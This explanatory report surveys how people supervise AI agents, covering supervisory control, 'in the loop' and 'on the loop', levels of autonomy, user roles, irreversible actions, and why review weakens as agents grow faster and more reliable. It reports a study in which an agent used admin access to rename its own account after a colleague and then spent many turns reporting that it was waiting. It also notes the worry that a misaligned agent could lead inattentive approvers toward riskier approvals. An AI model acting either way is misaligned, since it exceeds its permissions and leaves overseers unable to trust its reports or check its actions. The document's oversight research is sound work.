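# Human roles and human control as AI systems become more agentic

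## What is an AI agent, and what does supervising one involve?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions with tools, usually over many steps. A chatbot can answer a question about flights, but an agent can also search for a flight, book it and put it in the calendar. Its tools are ordinary software, such as a web browser, an email account or a program that runs code. Most of the vocabulary for describing supervision comes from cockpits, power stations and factories, where people have supervised automatic machinery for decades. It is less certain how well that vocabulary fits AI agents, because an agent may take hundreds of small actions after one instruction and choose most of them itself.

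Human control means people's ability to direct, stop and correct what a system does. Human oversight is the work of monitoring, checking, intervening in or overriding a system while it is in use. One can exist without the other. An operator who watches every screen but has no working stop button is overseeing the system without being able to control it. A manager who could switch the system off but never looks at it has some control but provides no oversight. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) limits oversight to the period when a system is deployed and acting, which excludes design reviews and later audits.

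### Autonomy, agency and the principal

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes autonomy from agency, two terms that many writers use interchangeably. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and agency as the capacity to form an intention and act on it. The paper leaves open whether software can intend anything, and uses "intention" loosely for whatever prompts an action. An AI agent's agency therefore depends mostly on its tools and permissions.

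In their example, an agent that can use only a calculator runs continuously in the background of an application, doing many calculations with nobody watching. It has low agency and high autonomy. An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback before continuing has higher agency, because it can do far more, but lower autonomy, because it does far less without a person.

Anyone who wants to limit an agent therefore has two levers. They can take away tools, or they can make the agent stop and ask. Feng and colleagues stress that the second lever is a design decision, separate from how capable the underlying model is: a developer can put a very able model behind a rule that it must consult its user before every action. (They go on to sort agents by five roles a user can take, from operator to observer.)

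The principal is the person or body on whose behalf an agent acts. The term comes from principal-agent theory in economics, which deals with delegation to somebody who knows things the principal does not. Such a principal can specify which actions are allowed, demand reports, and set constraints that make deviations easier to detect. Baum and colleagues borrow the vocabulary but drop the assumption that the agent has interests of its own, which the principal must align with incentives. The worry about an AI agent is that its training may have left it with dispositions that diverge from what the principal wants, or that its behaviour drifts, and incentives will not fix either problem.

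An agent's principal may be different from its immediate user. Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever issues the initial request for an agent's services, which can be another AI. If someone asks a chatbot a medical question and the chatbot passes it to a specialised medical agent, the chatbot is the medical agent's user. The person who asked is still the principal, though they may not know that the medical agent exists.

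### Dividing the work between people and machines

Researchers usually trace the study of how to divide work between people and machines to a report on air traffic control, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951). In it, Fitts and nine other psychologists advised the American body planning the future system. They began with four arrangements: full automation; automation with a person monitoring; machines doing most of the work while people perform certain critical functions; and people in charge, aided by better displays and computers. To choose among these, they compared what people and machines each did better.

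| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Holding information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal of information for years and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
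| Inductive reasoning, from many cases to a general principle | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

The natural way to use the list is to automate the tasks in the right-hand column and leave those in the left-hand column to people. Fitts and his colleagues hedged the list because they could not foresee what engineers might build. This was wise, since AI systems now recognise patterns, improvise and reason from examples, and much of the left-hand column no longer describes work that only a person can do. Critics also found a deeper fault, which is that the list treats a job as a set of separate tasks to be assigned to whichever side is stronger, when automating one task tends to change the tasks that remain. By 1962 the list's editor had come to think the exercise rather trivial.

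The psychologists' views on monitoring have lasted better. They were wary of the second arrangement, automation with a person watching, because people with little to do for long periods grow bored and inattentive and sometimes fall asleep. A controller who takes over in an emergency also needs to understand the traffic at that moment and shortly before it, which means following it all along. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge later made such difficulties famous as one of the "ironies of automation". Fitts and the group proposed instead that machines monitor people and block dangerous mistakes, such as assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. They presented the weakness of human monitors as a hypothesis that still needed testing in real workplaces.

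### Supervisory control

By the early 1980s, the arrangement that worried Fitts had become an ordinary job. Computers did much of the detailed work in power plants and aircraft, and operators had moved from controlling the process to supervising the computers that controlled it. Engineers call this supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, explain the name by comparing it to managing staff. A supervisor gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report the results in summary. In the strict sense of the term, the computer also responds to new information by itself, with only a blanket authorisation from the supervisor. An AI agent fits this strict sense because it sends a message, reads the reply and acts on it without needing to be told to continue.

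Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, divided the supervisor's work into a cycle of five functions:

1. Plan: decide what the computer should control automatically, and when to shut it down.
2. Teach: program the plan into the computer. (The 1984 text has "instruct".)
3. Monitor: watch the automatic operation and make small adjustments.
4. Intervene: break in to stop a task, start another, or deal with an emergency by hand.
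5. Learn: use the experience to plan better next time.

The cycle contains faster and slower loops. While monitoring, the supervisor makes adjustments at very short intervals. After an intervention, the supervisor returns to instructing the computer, which takes longer, and applying lessons to new plans is slower still. Sheridan and Hennessy also point out that no supervisor can be aware of everything happening in the system at once. The supervisor has to rely on what the system reports and judge whether to trust it. Operators who distrust a system that works well may spend so much time checking it that doing the task themselves would be quicker.

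Baum and colleagues apply the five functions to an example they call the Secretary Agent. The head of a research group has an AI agent manage her correspondence. The agent sorts messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings, declines low-priority requests and passes on whatever needs her attention. It handles dozens of items an hour from collaborators, students, journalists and administrative staff, and what she may disclose varies by correspondent.

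She plans when she decides what the agent may handle alone. It might accept a student's meeting request but leave a journalist's for her. She teaches the agent by writing these decisions into its instructions, perhaps with a rule that no reply may mention unpublished results, and by setting its permissions. She monitors by reading messages as they go out, and intervenes by stopping a reply or taking over a thread. She learns by reviewing the log later and changing the instructions if, for example, the agent has been declining invitations she would have liked to accept.

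Supervision is difficult in the middle of the cycle, while the agent is acting. If she reads everything, at forty items an hour, she has ninety seconds for each and no time for research, which defeats the purpose of having the agent. If she only checks overall patterns once a week, she saves time but may discover on Friday that a reply on Monday revealed a colleague's result. Baum and colleagues infer that supervision has to happen mainly before and after the agent acts, and they call the earlier part "anticipatory oversight".

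That makes planning and teaching especially important, and it makes the comparison with a power station less apt. An operator can set a temperature and check whether the plant is holding it, but no gauge shows whether the agent is keeping the group on good terms with its collaborators. A human secretary would learn such things over years in the office, and the head of the group could ask whether the secretary saw why a certain message mattered. Baum and colleagues doubt that either approach works reliably with an AI agent, because it lacks those years of experience and a conversation may not change its underlying dispositions. The head of the group therefore has to write down much that she would never need to explain to a person.

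### In the loop and on the loop

Two phrases commonly describe a person's role in supervising an agent. A human is "in the loop" when the system cannot complete an action without that person's decision, as when the Secretary Agent holds every draft until its principal presses "send". A human is "on the loop" when the system acts by itself while the person watches and can step in, as when the agent sends its own replies while its principal monitors the outbox.

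The loop in both phrases was originally a control loop, the circuit in which a machine measures the effect of its output and corrects it, and neither phrase began as the name of a safeguard. In *Human Where?*, Anderson and Fort (2022) searched old technical literature for the origins of the phrases. The first clear printed use they found was in a 1958 report by the US Naval Research Laboratory, though engineers were probably speaking of humans in the loop by the 1940s. The early work concerned aiming missiles, and it treated the operator as one component among others, and a troublesome one because human behaviour is hard to put into an equation. Two of the researchers involved, Birmingham and Taylor, recommended in 1954 that the operator's task be no more complex, where practicable, than that of a simple amplifier.

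"Human on the loop" is a newer term. The earliest use that Anderson and Fort found, from 2000, concerns touch-feedback devices for exploring virtual museum objects and doesn't involve supervision. The present meaning owes more to military drones. In its long-range plan for unmanned aircraft, the United States Air Force (2009) used "man on the loop" as another name for supervisory control. The first use in the monitoring sense that Anderson and Fort list came two years later. The Air Force expected that by 2047 machines would observe, decide and act within micro- or nanoseconds. No person can approve decisions at that speed, so humans would increasingly move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", where they would monitor how certain decisions were carried out and keep the power to override them.

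Campaigners against autonomous weapons took up the same terms. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) defines an in-the-loop weapon as one that uses force only on a human command, an on-the-loop weapon as one that selects targets and fires under an operator who can override it, and an out-of-the-loop weapon as one that needs no human input. In a follow-up paper, Human Rights Watch (2013) counted some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous too, reasoning that a person may technically be on the loop but supervise so little that the weapon is effectively out of it. An AI agent could likewise be effectively unsupervised if nobody reads its outbox.

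"In the loop" can be just as ambiguous. Anderson and Fort note that an expert group advising the European Commission defined it in 2019 as the capability to intervene in every decision cycle of a system. Someone can have that capability and never use it, so this definition is much weaker than a rule that nothing happens until a person decides. A company that promises a human in the loop may mean either.

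### Four questions about the boundary

Both phrases refer to the moment when someone approves or vetoes an action. To find the boundary between person and system, one has to ask who sets the goal, who chooses the action, who can stop it, and who is accountable for it.

With older automation, it tends to be easy to say who decides, who acts and who is responsible. Sheridan and Hennessy describe an elevator operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button to reverse the automatic closing. The operator decides where the elevator goes, and a relay closes the door unless the operator stops it. If the door hits the passenger, the operator is responsible for not pressing the button, or the maintenance firm is responsible if the button did not work.

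For the Secretary Agent, the four questions no longer have one clear answer each, which is what people mean when they say the line between humans and AI systems is "blurring". Its principal set the goal by telling it to manage her correspondence, but the agent broke this down into smaller goals, and one of them may be to keep her Fridays free, which she never asked for. The agent chose the words of a given reply, working from her instructions and from a model that some company trained. She can switch the agent off at any time, but that doesn't recall the message it sent while she was teaching. If that message did harm, she might have to answer for it, and so might the developer.

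A person may keep control of the goal but lose track of the actions, as the head of the research group does, or may approve every action in a plan whose goal somebody else has set.

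## Which roles can a person hold alongside an AI agent?

"In the loop" and "on the loop" name only two positions, and a person can hold several others. Engineers had a finer scale two decades before "on the loop" appeared in print. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, were studying remotely operated vehicles with mechanical arms. Divers were reaching the depths at which they could safely work, and nobody could yet build a robot to replace them. The likely future was a machine that did some of the work by computer and left the rest to an operator on the surface. Their scale has ten levels:

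1. The person does the whole job, up to handing it to the computer to carry out.
2. The computer works out the options.
3. The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person can ignore.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person decides whether to do it.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and gives the person enough warning to stop it.
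7. The computer does the whole job and always reports afterwards.
8. The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks.
9. The computer does the whole job and decides whether to report.
10. The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to report.

A person who must approve every action is at level 5, and one who can only veto is at level 6, so the two familiar phrases cover only two adjacent levels near the middle of the scale. Levels 2 to 6 differ in who chooses the action, while levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person finds out afterwards. An operator at level 9 has as much say over the action as one at level 7, but may never find out about an action they would have objected to.

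A single number also doesn't show which part of the job the computer does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting, and rates automation separately for each. For example, one flight-booking program might search every airline, rank the results, let the traveller choose, and then complete the purchase, so automation is high at every stage except deciding. A company's travel system might instead choose the flight and make the employee buy the ticket. Both would fall near the middle of a ten-level scale, though they leave the traveller with very different work.

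### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues rank AI agents by what they leave for the user to do. The user can be an operator, a collaborator, a consultant, an approver or an observer. In their example, a request for research on the economic impact of generative AI, the model, its tools and the computer it works on stay the same, and only the user's role changes. A conference trip shows the same differences and also puts money at stake. Suppose the head of a research group asks an agent to book her trip to a three-day meeting in Lisbon. The agent can browse the web, fill in forms, read her calendar and pay by card.

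As an **operator**, she plans the trip herself. She decides to look at flights before hotels, and the agent summarises the fare rules and fills in the passenger form when she asks. It can also propose actions, such as a search, but takes them only if she accepts. It leaves matters of taste to her, such as whether a six o'clock departure is worth the saving. She keeps full control but saves less time than in any other role. Feng and colleagues put Microsoft Copilot at this level, and think the level suits expert work where mistakes have serious consequences.

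As a **collaborator**, she shares the planning with the agent. It drafts a plan and she edits it, perhaps leaving the flights to the agent and booking the hotel herself because she knows the city. She can follow its progress, rewrite what it has done, and take over if it keeps reloading the same airline's page. But she no longer has sole charge of the plan, and because she and the agent work on separate tasks at the same time, it may be busy when she wants it.

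A **consultant** has much less control. The agent plans and does nearly everything, and asks her for information it lacks, such as whether she would accept a layover to save money. She can comment, pause it and request changes, but she may have no way to edit its work or take over. If it misspells her name on the ticket, she has to tell it to correct the mistake, and it may not do so. Her control depends on how well the agent interprets her messages.

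The agent consults an **approver** only when it gets stuck, needs something like a password, or is about to take a consequential action. She can specify beforehand which actions need her approval, such as any payment over €300. The agent shows her its plan but doesn't ask for her opinion on it. It might ask a consultant "What matters to you in a hotel?", but it would ask an approver "Book this hotel for three nights?" If she refuses, the agent will offer alternatives, but she doesn't shape the choice from the start. Feng and colleagues recommend this level for work with many low-stakes decisions. They worry that approvers will stop paying attention, and that a misaligned agent could exploit this by gradually leading them to approve riskier actions.

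An **observer** can read the log and press an emergency switch that stops everything, but the agent makes all the decisions and works around obstacles without asking. The observer can no longer refuse an individual purchase, so she has less control than a human on the loop, who can override one action and let the others continue. If she dislikes the hotel and presses the switch after the agent has paid for the flights, she is left with a partly booked trip. Feng and colleagues concede that the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They think these agents might be justified where the material is so complex that a user's input would make the result worse, or where the agent runs in a closed environment and can't affect the outside world.

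An AI can fill any of these roles, since an agent's user can be another AI. The head of the group might ask a general assistant to arrange the trip, and the assistant might delegate the hotel booking to a booking company's agent. Before it pays, the booking agent asks its user, the assistant, for approval, and the assistant approves. The booking agent has followed its rules, but no person has seen the price. A low level of autonomy therefore guarantees human control only if the user is human.

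### Can a developer choose any level?

The trip supports, up to a point, Feng and colleagues' claim that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, since the same software can serve a user in any of the five roles. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) describes an older case, in which early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than NASA let them. Because failure would have been so expensive, a large team of engineers directed the rovers in detail. The rovers had what the paper calls self-sufficiency, the ability to manage without help, but NASA withheld self-directedness, or freedom from outside control. People can also make the opposite mistake of letting a machine run freely in situations it can't handle.

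The claim is also hard to reconcile with assisted evaluation, Feng and colleagues' own method for measuring autonomy. An evaluator sets a pass mark and runs the agent on test tasks without help. If the agent passes, it goes into the observer category. If it fails, a standby user gives it the kind of help an approver would give, then the kind a consultant would, and so on until it passes. The help it needed determines its level.

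This procedure measures how much an agent needs human involvement, which depends heavily on the agent's capability. If a developer swapped in a better model without changing when the agent must ask, the agent's level could rise. The procedure could also give the same level to an agent that can't finish a task without help and one that could finish it easily but has instructions to wait for approval.

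At the middle levels, the agent has to know when to ask. An agent that stops before every action, or never stops, doesn't need this judgment. But an agent that consults its user has to recognise when a choice depends on her preferences, and one that seeks approval has to recognise which actions are consequential, unless somebody has listed them. Feng and colleagues treat both as open questions. If the agent doesn't recognise that buying a non-refundable fare is consequential, its user becomes an observer of that purchase, whatever role the developer intended for her.

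The claim is most convincing when it is about what an agent is allowed to do. A developer can decide how much an agent may do on its own, and users can often change this in its settings, but these decisions don't ensure that the agent will ask at the right moments.

### Assisted people and supervised AI

A person shifts from doing the job with an AI's help to supervising an AI that does the job somewhere between the roles of operator and observer. Cheng and Cheng (2026) use two terms from Natarajan and colleagues to describe this shift in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*. In an "AI-in-the-loop" system, the person makes the decisions and the AI supplies analysis or recommendations. In a "human-in-the-loop" system, the AI drives the decisions and a person steps in selectively, which is looser than the strict sense of "in the loop". They note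 that many systems described as human-in-the-loop are really AI-in-the-loop.

The two arrangements fail in different ways, so they need different tests. An assisted person may misread the AI's output or rely on it too much, so an evaluator should check whether people make better decisions with it. For example, a flight-search tool could do well on an accuracy test because it always finds the best fares, but display them so badly that travellers overlook an overnight layover and book bad flights. A supervised AI may take a wrong action itself, so its own accuracy and reliability matter more.

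One trip can involve both arrangements. The agent estimates the cost of going to Lisbon and lists calendar clashes, and the head of the group decides whether to go. Once she says yes, the agent chooses and books the travel, and comes back to her only if the price exceeds her limit. If the airline cancels her flight overnight, the agent might rebook it before she wakes up. But if the only remaining flight would make her miss her talk, it should hand the decision back to her.

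Cheng and Cheng trace this switching to the agent's ability to act. Once software can carry out its own recommendations, decisions start to shift to it, and the designer brings the person back in when a case involves risk, uncertainty or ambiguity, or when a policy requires it. The division of decisions can also change over months. They suggest that when people repeatedly approve similar actions, an organisation may be able to automate those actions. This inference is risky because an approver who had stopped reading the requests would leave the same record.

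People don't always know which role they have. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) cites a study by Shome and colleagues in which participants were unsure of their role, and some misunderstood when they needed to take over. Some also hesitated to instruct the agent because they couldn't tell how much it would do in response, which the researchers called "prompt gambling".

### The case against levels

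If the person's role changes several times during one booking, a single level for the whole agent describes that role poorly. Critics of automation scales raised this problem long before AI agents existed, and some objected to dividing work into portions at all.

*MABA-MABA or Abracadabra* (Dekker and Woods, 2002) criticizes lists like Fitts's, which engineers call MABA-MABA lists, for "men are better at, machines are better at". Because automation forces people to adapt their skills and routines, Dekker and Woods would rather ask how to make people and automation work well together. Parasuraman and colleagues had already accepted that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. They disagree with Dekker and Woods about whether a designer who knows this can still make good use of a scale of automation levels.

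The US military tried to use levels of autonomy to guide development. The armed services spent time and money on competing definitions and turned the levels into roadmaps for building better unmanned vehicles. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the military, reviewed many military-funded studies of the levels. It found them of little help to designers and told the military to stop using levels as a guide.

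The task force objected that a mission consists of many functions, several of which may run at once. The division of work between people and computers can differ for each function and change from one phase to the next. For example, a drone might fly itself between two points while a person interprets its video. The task force thought that designers who aimed for a particular level tended to neglect the displays that show operators what a vehicle is doing. Extra staff then had to fill the gaps.

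Much of this criticism concerns misuse. According to the Defense Science Board, Sheridan's taxonomy provided terms for describing how a person and a machine were interacting at a given moment in a mission. Later readers took it to mean that a vehicle operates at one level throughout a mission, and that each level is a harder engineering goal than the one below.

Bradshaw and colleagues responded to the task force and added objections of their own. The most damaging is that the levels don't always have a clear order. If one agent picks the flight to Lisbon without asking but waits for permission to pay, and another asks which flight to take and then pays without asking, it isn't obvious which is more autonomous. Bradshaw and colleagues also object that levels describe how to separate duties, when many of the hard problems are about teamwork, such as whether people can see what a machine is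 doing and predict what it will do next.

They also compare what designers expect from automation with what people experience. Designers expect it to free people from work, but it creates new mental work, often at bad moments. Designers also expect people to need less knowledge, but people need new knowledge and may lack the context for the decisions they still have to make.

The Lisbon trip would create work of this kind. As an approver, the head of the group no longer compares flights, but she has to write the conditions for approval, keep track of who has her card details, and judge a hotel without having seen the alternatives. If the airline cancels her flight, she may have to sort out a booking whose terms she never read. She may not save much time overall. Bradshaw and colleagues cite a "law of stretched systems", which holds that people exploit any improvement to work faster and do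 more. She might, for example, accept more invitations.

These critics overlap a good deal, since David Woods co-wrote both papers and one of the papers is a commentary on the task force's report. Their evidence also comes from older machines. The task force complained that levels focus on the computer and neglect its collaboration with the operator. That complaint applies only partly to Feng and colleagues' scale, because its five roles describe that collaboration. But the scale still gives a whole agent one level.

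### What the scales are still good for

Scales of automation give designers options between full automation and none. Designers had traditionally assigned each task to either a person or a machine. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes an experiment with several levels of automation. Researchers hoped intermediate levels would keep operators involved, so they would understand what was happening and perform better if they had to step in.

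Results from such experiments may not carry over to real workplaces. In an exchange with the human factors researcher Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that existing models of automation levels may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. Designers can therefore use a scale to find designs worth testing, but they shouldn't rely on it to predict how people will perform.

Regulators have a different reason to want levels, because rules need thresholds. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) cites the standard levels of driving automation as proof that a scale can be the basis for regulation where safety is at stake. The framework helps organisations rate the risk of agents they build, and it uses Feng and colleagues' five roles. On this measure, an agent is low-risk if its user is an operator or collaborator, medium-risk if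 the user is a consultant or approver, and high-risk if the user is an observer.

The level is only one input, however. The framework also scores an agent on twelve dimensions, including how many people a failure could affect and whether anyone could undo the agent's actions. A high score on any one dimension makes the agent high-risk. Full authority to carry out transactions earns a high score, so the agent booking the trip to Lisbon could be high-risk even with its user as a collaborator.

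Feng and colleagues compare two agents to show why the level of autonomy shouldn't be the only basis for judging an agent's risk. One can earn money entirely by itself, while the other can do so only after a user clicks "approve". The second agent has a lower level of autonomy, but the risks are about the same.

It would make more sense to assign levels to actions than to agents. The head of the group could be an observer while the agent searches for flights, a consultant when it chooses a hotel, and an approver before it makes a payment. This answers the objection that one agent performs many functions, and it is close to how the Defense Science Board thought Sheridan intended the levels to be used. However, she would also have to decide which level each action belongs to before the agent starts.

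## Why does human control weaken as AI systems advance?

The head of the research group can decide in advance which actions need her approval only if she can foresee what her agent might do. She could probably do this for an agent that only books flights and hotels, but it gets harder as the agent gains tools. Two other kinds of progress also make control harder. Agents make fewer mistakes, which changes how people check them, and they work for longer without stopping to ask.

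It helps to consider these changes separately, as changes in variety (the range of actions an agent can take), precision (how seldom its actions are wrong) and autonomy, because they don't always happen together. Zhu and Cai (2026) point out in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that people call a system "more agentic" when it has a stronger model, better software around the model, longer tasks, or access to an environment where its actions have greater consequences. None of these implies the others. For example, connecting an agent to a payment system adds variety without making it more precise, while a better model may make it more precise without adding any tools.

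### Variety

People want AI agents because they can handle requests that nobody programmed. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this flexibility makes it impossible to list every sequence of actions, or every failure, beforehand. An engineer can do that for an elevator door, which can open, close or jam. Testing an agent before release therefore can't cover everything, and testing behaviour over many steps costs far more than testing single answers. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that somebody has to judge what the agent does while it is running.

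*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. The agent had administrator access to the company chat, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A cautious manager might have forbidden the agent to delete files or spend money, but probably wouldn't have thought to forbid it to rename its account after a colleague.

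The manager could instead list what the agent may do and block everything else, which would have stopped the renaming. But a short list removes some of the flexibility that made the agent attractive, and it does not prevent mistakes in permitted actions. The agent needed permission to send messages, so the list would not have stopped it from sending one to the wrong person.

Zhu and Cai reviewed research and technical specifications published up to August 2026. They found stronger evidence that agents can act in more places than evidence that anyone can verify what agents do there. They present this as a judgment about selected sources, not a measured trend. They also note that a narrow coding agent, whose work people can test and compare with the previous version, may be easier to verify than a stronger general model that operates someone's account by clicking through it.

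### Precision

The principal of the Secretary Agent would have good reason to read its next reply if every tenth one contained a mistake, but she has much less reason after five hundred good replies. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 regular users of generative AI, one of whom described checking the system's work at first, then deciding it was good enough to leave alone. The interviewees checked more when the stakes were high and less when they were in a hurry, which is mostly sensible. But users can't tell from a long record of success when the next output will be wrong.

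Rare errors are also harder to notice, even for someone who is still looking. Human factors research has found that people monitoring for a signal detect it less well when it is rarer and when they have been watching longer. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) takes this finding as its starting point.

The errors that remain may also be more plausible, because developers can fix the mistakes that users notice and report. Dissanayake and colleagues then ran an experiment in which 36 people programmed with an AI agent, whose code sometimes passed the supplied checks but broke a less obvious requirement. Participants who missed such a defect were usually still confident in the code. They caught half the hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one in eleven when a single correct task came in between. The sample for that comparison is small,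 but the result suggests that one success can be enough to make people less careful.

An agent that errs once in ten thousand actions is better than one that errs once in a hundred, even with nobody watching. But a person watching the more reliable agent contributes less and is less likely to catch an error when one occurs.

### Autonomy and the reactive-oversight dilemma

When a system scores loan applications, a loan officer can review each score before acting on it. With an agent, people may have no similar chance to review a decision before it takes effect. Baum and colleagues describe an agent's work as a stream of "micro-actions", each of which may matter little, although together they can do serious harm.

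Two examples involving the Secretary Agent show how individually reasonable actions can add up to an outcome its user never approved. In the first, the agent declines several meetings over a week, each for a good reason, such as a taken slot or a peripheral topic. But students tend to ask at short notice, when journalists and collaborators have usually already booked, so most of the refusals fall on students who wanted supervision. The user, who is their supervisor, would never have agreed to that, but no single refusal would have alerted her. In the second, the agent forwards an unpublished manuscript to a colleague who asked for it, which seems harmless. After half a dozen such forwards, confidential work is circulating more widely than she would ever have allowed.

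Both cases illustrate a dilemma in reactive oversight, which responds to actions as they occur or afterwards. Reviewing each action defeats the purpose of having the agent, but reviewing overall patterns comes too late, because the actions that form a pattern have already happened. Even a supervisor who read everything might miss the pattern, since each refusal looks justified by itself.

Wang and colleagues provide some evidence on timing. They examined 95 failed runs of systems made up of several agents, and traced each failure back to the earliest error that led to it. The typical error entered after 18 per cent of the run, and the typical distance from there to the visible symptom was a further 67 per cent. Someone who waits for a sign of trouble will therefore tend to step in near the end. (An AI model did the tracing, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. Wang and colleagues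 did compare its results with human labels for most of the runs, and it often placed the origin earlier than people had placed the decisive mistake.)

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, call a closely related problem the "reduced-supervision paradox". An agent becomes more useful as people stop inspecting each step, but accountability then depends more on whatever replaces the inspection, such as permissions, logs and points where the agent must stop. They looked for these in 63 public papers and documents about agents. Of these, 40 clearly described how the agent used its tools, but only 6 clearly described where it had to stop for a check, and only 2 clearly described how anyone could recover from a mistake. Developers may have controls that they don't describe in public.

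### Does the dilemma hold for short or reversible tasks?

If a task has only a few steps, a person can review them all and still save time. Many agents in commercial use take few enough steps for this, or did recently. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan et al., 2025) draws on a survey of 306 practitioners and interviews with 20 teams that had deployed agents. It found that 68 per cent of the agents in production took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, according to the summary in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026).

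Practitioners do face this dilemma. The same survey found that they deliberately limited their agents' autonomy to keep them reliable, giving up some of what an agent could do in exchange for being able to check it. As agents become dependable enough for longer tasks, practitioners who make that choice give up more.

Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards is too late only if nobody can repair the damage. If a supervisor notices on Friday that her agent has been turning students away, she can apologise and offer them new times, though they will have lost a week. But if the agent has sent a manuscript to half a dozen colleagues and they have read it, she can't undo that.

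In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) compiled a draft register of 536 tools that agents can use and sorted them by how far someone could undo their effects. Of these tools, 333 only read information. Of the other 203, 115 are in the least reversible class, which includes anything that delivers content to outsiders. These labels are provisional. When one of the two researchers rated a sample with an AI's help, only about half of the ratings matched the register, and nearly all the others placed the tool in a less reversible class than the register had.

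An undo command does not solve the problem either. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exactly restoring an earlier state: a full record of it exists, the person in charge can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Even then, restoring yesterday's copy of a shared file may erase what a colleague added this morning. Wang and colleagues judged that resetting the agent to the moment before its error would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again after the reset.

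Little research on agents addresses how to repair their mistakes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memories and run continuously, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works. Even fewer had a way to undo effects outside the agent, such as a payment.

A middle course is to review only the actions that matter. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Microsoft's argument that agents should refer only higher-impact or uncertain actions to a person. It also cites warnings from Anthropic and Perplexity about approval fatigue, the decline in attention when someone is asked to approve many actions. Shi and DiFranzo similarly distinguish steps that only read, which may need no interruption, from steps that change something. The interruption has to come before the change, because asking for approval is useless after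 a payment or message has gone out.

Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule of this sort on recorded agent runs. In 1,209 harmless runs, the rule would have required approval for 1,904 of the agents' 8,761 tool calls, or about one in five. In another 29 runs, an attacker had misdirected the agent and the researchers could identify the action responsible. The rule would have paused the agent at that action in all 29 runs, or in 18 if they treated reading web pages as harmless. Because they replayed old recordings, they could not test whether a person would have spotted the attack and refused approval.

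Selective approval therefore narrows the dilemma but does not resolve it. The dilemma is most serious when the task is long and harm builds up from actions that look innocent and cannot be undone. Even the manuscripts would have been safe if the agent had been required to ask before sending unpublished work. But someone would have had to think of that rule first, which is why Baum and colleagues want supervisors to do so much of their work before the agent starts.

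### How much can a reviewer catch?

A supervisor who can't review everything may decide to review a sample. A simple formula gives the number of harmful actions she will catch in an hour:

caught per hour = N × q × c × d

Here N is the number of actions per hour, q is the share of them that are harmful, c is the share she reviews, and d is her detection rate, the probability that she recognises a harmful action she reviews. The invented numbers below compare one agent with a successor that is ten times faster and ten times safer. The reviewer spends twenty seconds on each action, so she can read 180 an hour.

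| | First agent | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per hour (N) | 600 | 6,000 |
| Harmful share (q) | 0.002 | 0.0002 |
| Harmful actions per hour (N × q) | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Share reviewed (c) | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Detection rate (d) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Caught per hour | 0.18 | 0.018 |
| Missed per hour | 1.02 | 1.182 |

The successor is safer but faster, so it does as much harm per hour as the first agent. The reviewer works just as hard but catches a tenth as much. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this condition "oversight saturation" and warns that it can begin long before any failure reveals it. Adding agents makes it worse because each one increases N.

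The example assumes that people use the extra speed to get more done. If the successor performed the same 600 actions in six minutes and then stopped, it would take only 0.12 harmful actions, a clear improvement. The people who deploy it decide whether it stops there, and the "law of stretched systems" predicts that they will give it more to do.

The formula also assumes that the reviewer picks actions at random. Suppose instead that 80 per cent of the harm comes from 180 sensitive actions each hour, such as payments and messages to outsiders, and that she reviews only those. She would then catch 1.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.48 harmful actions an hour, more than she caught with the first agent. Good targeting can therefore offset much of the effect of an agent's speed, but it depends on knowing which actions are sensitive, and this becomes less certain as the agent's work becomes more varied.

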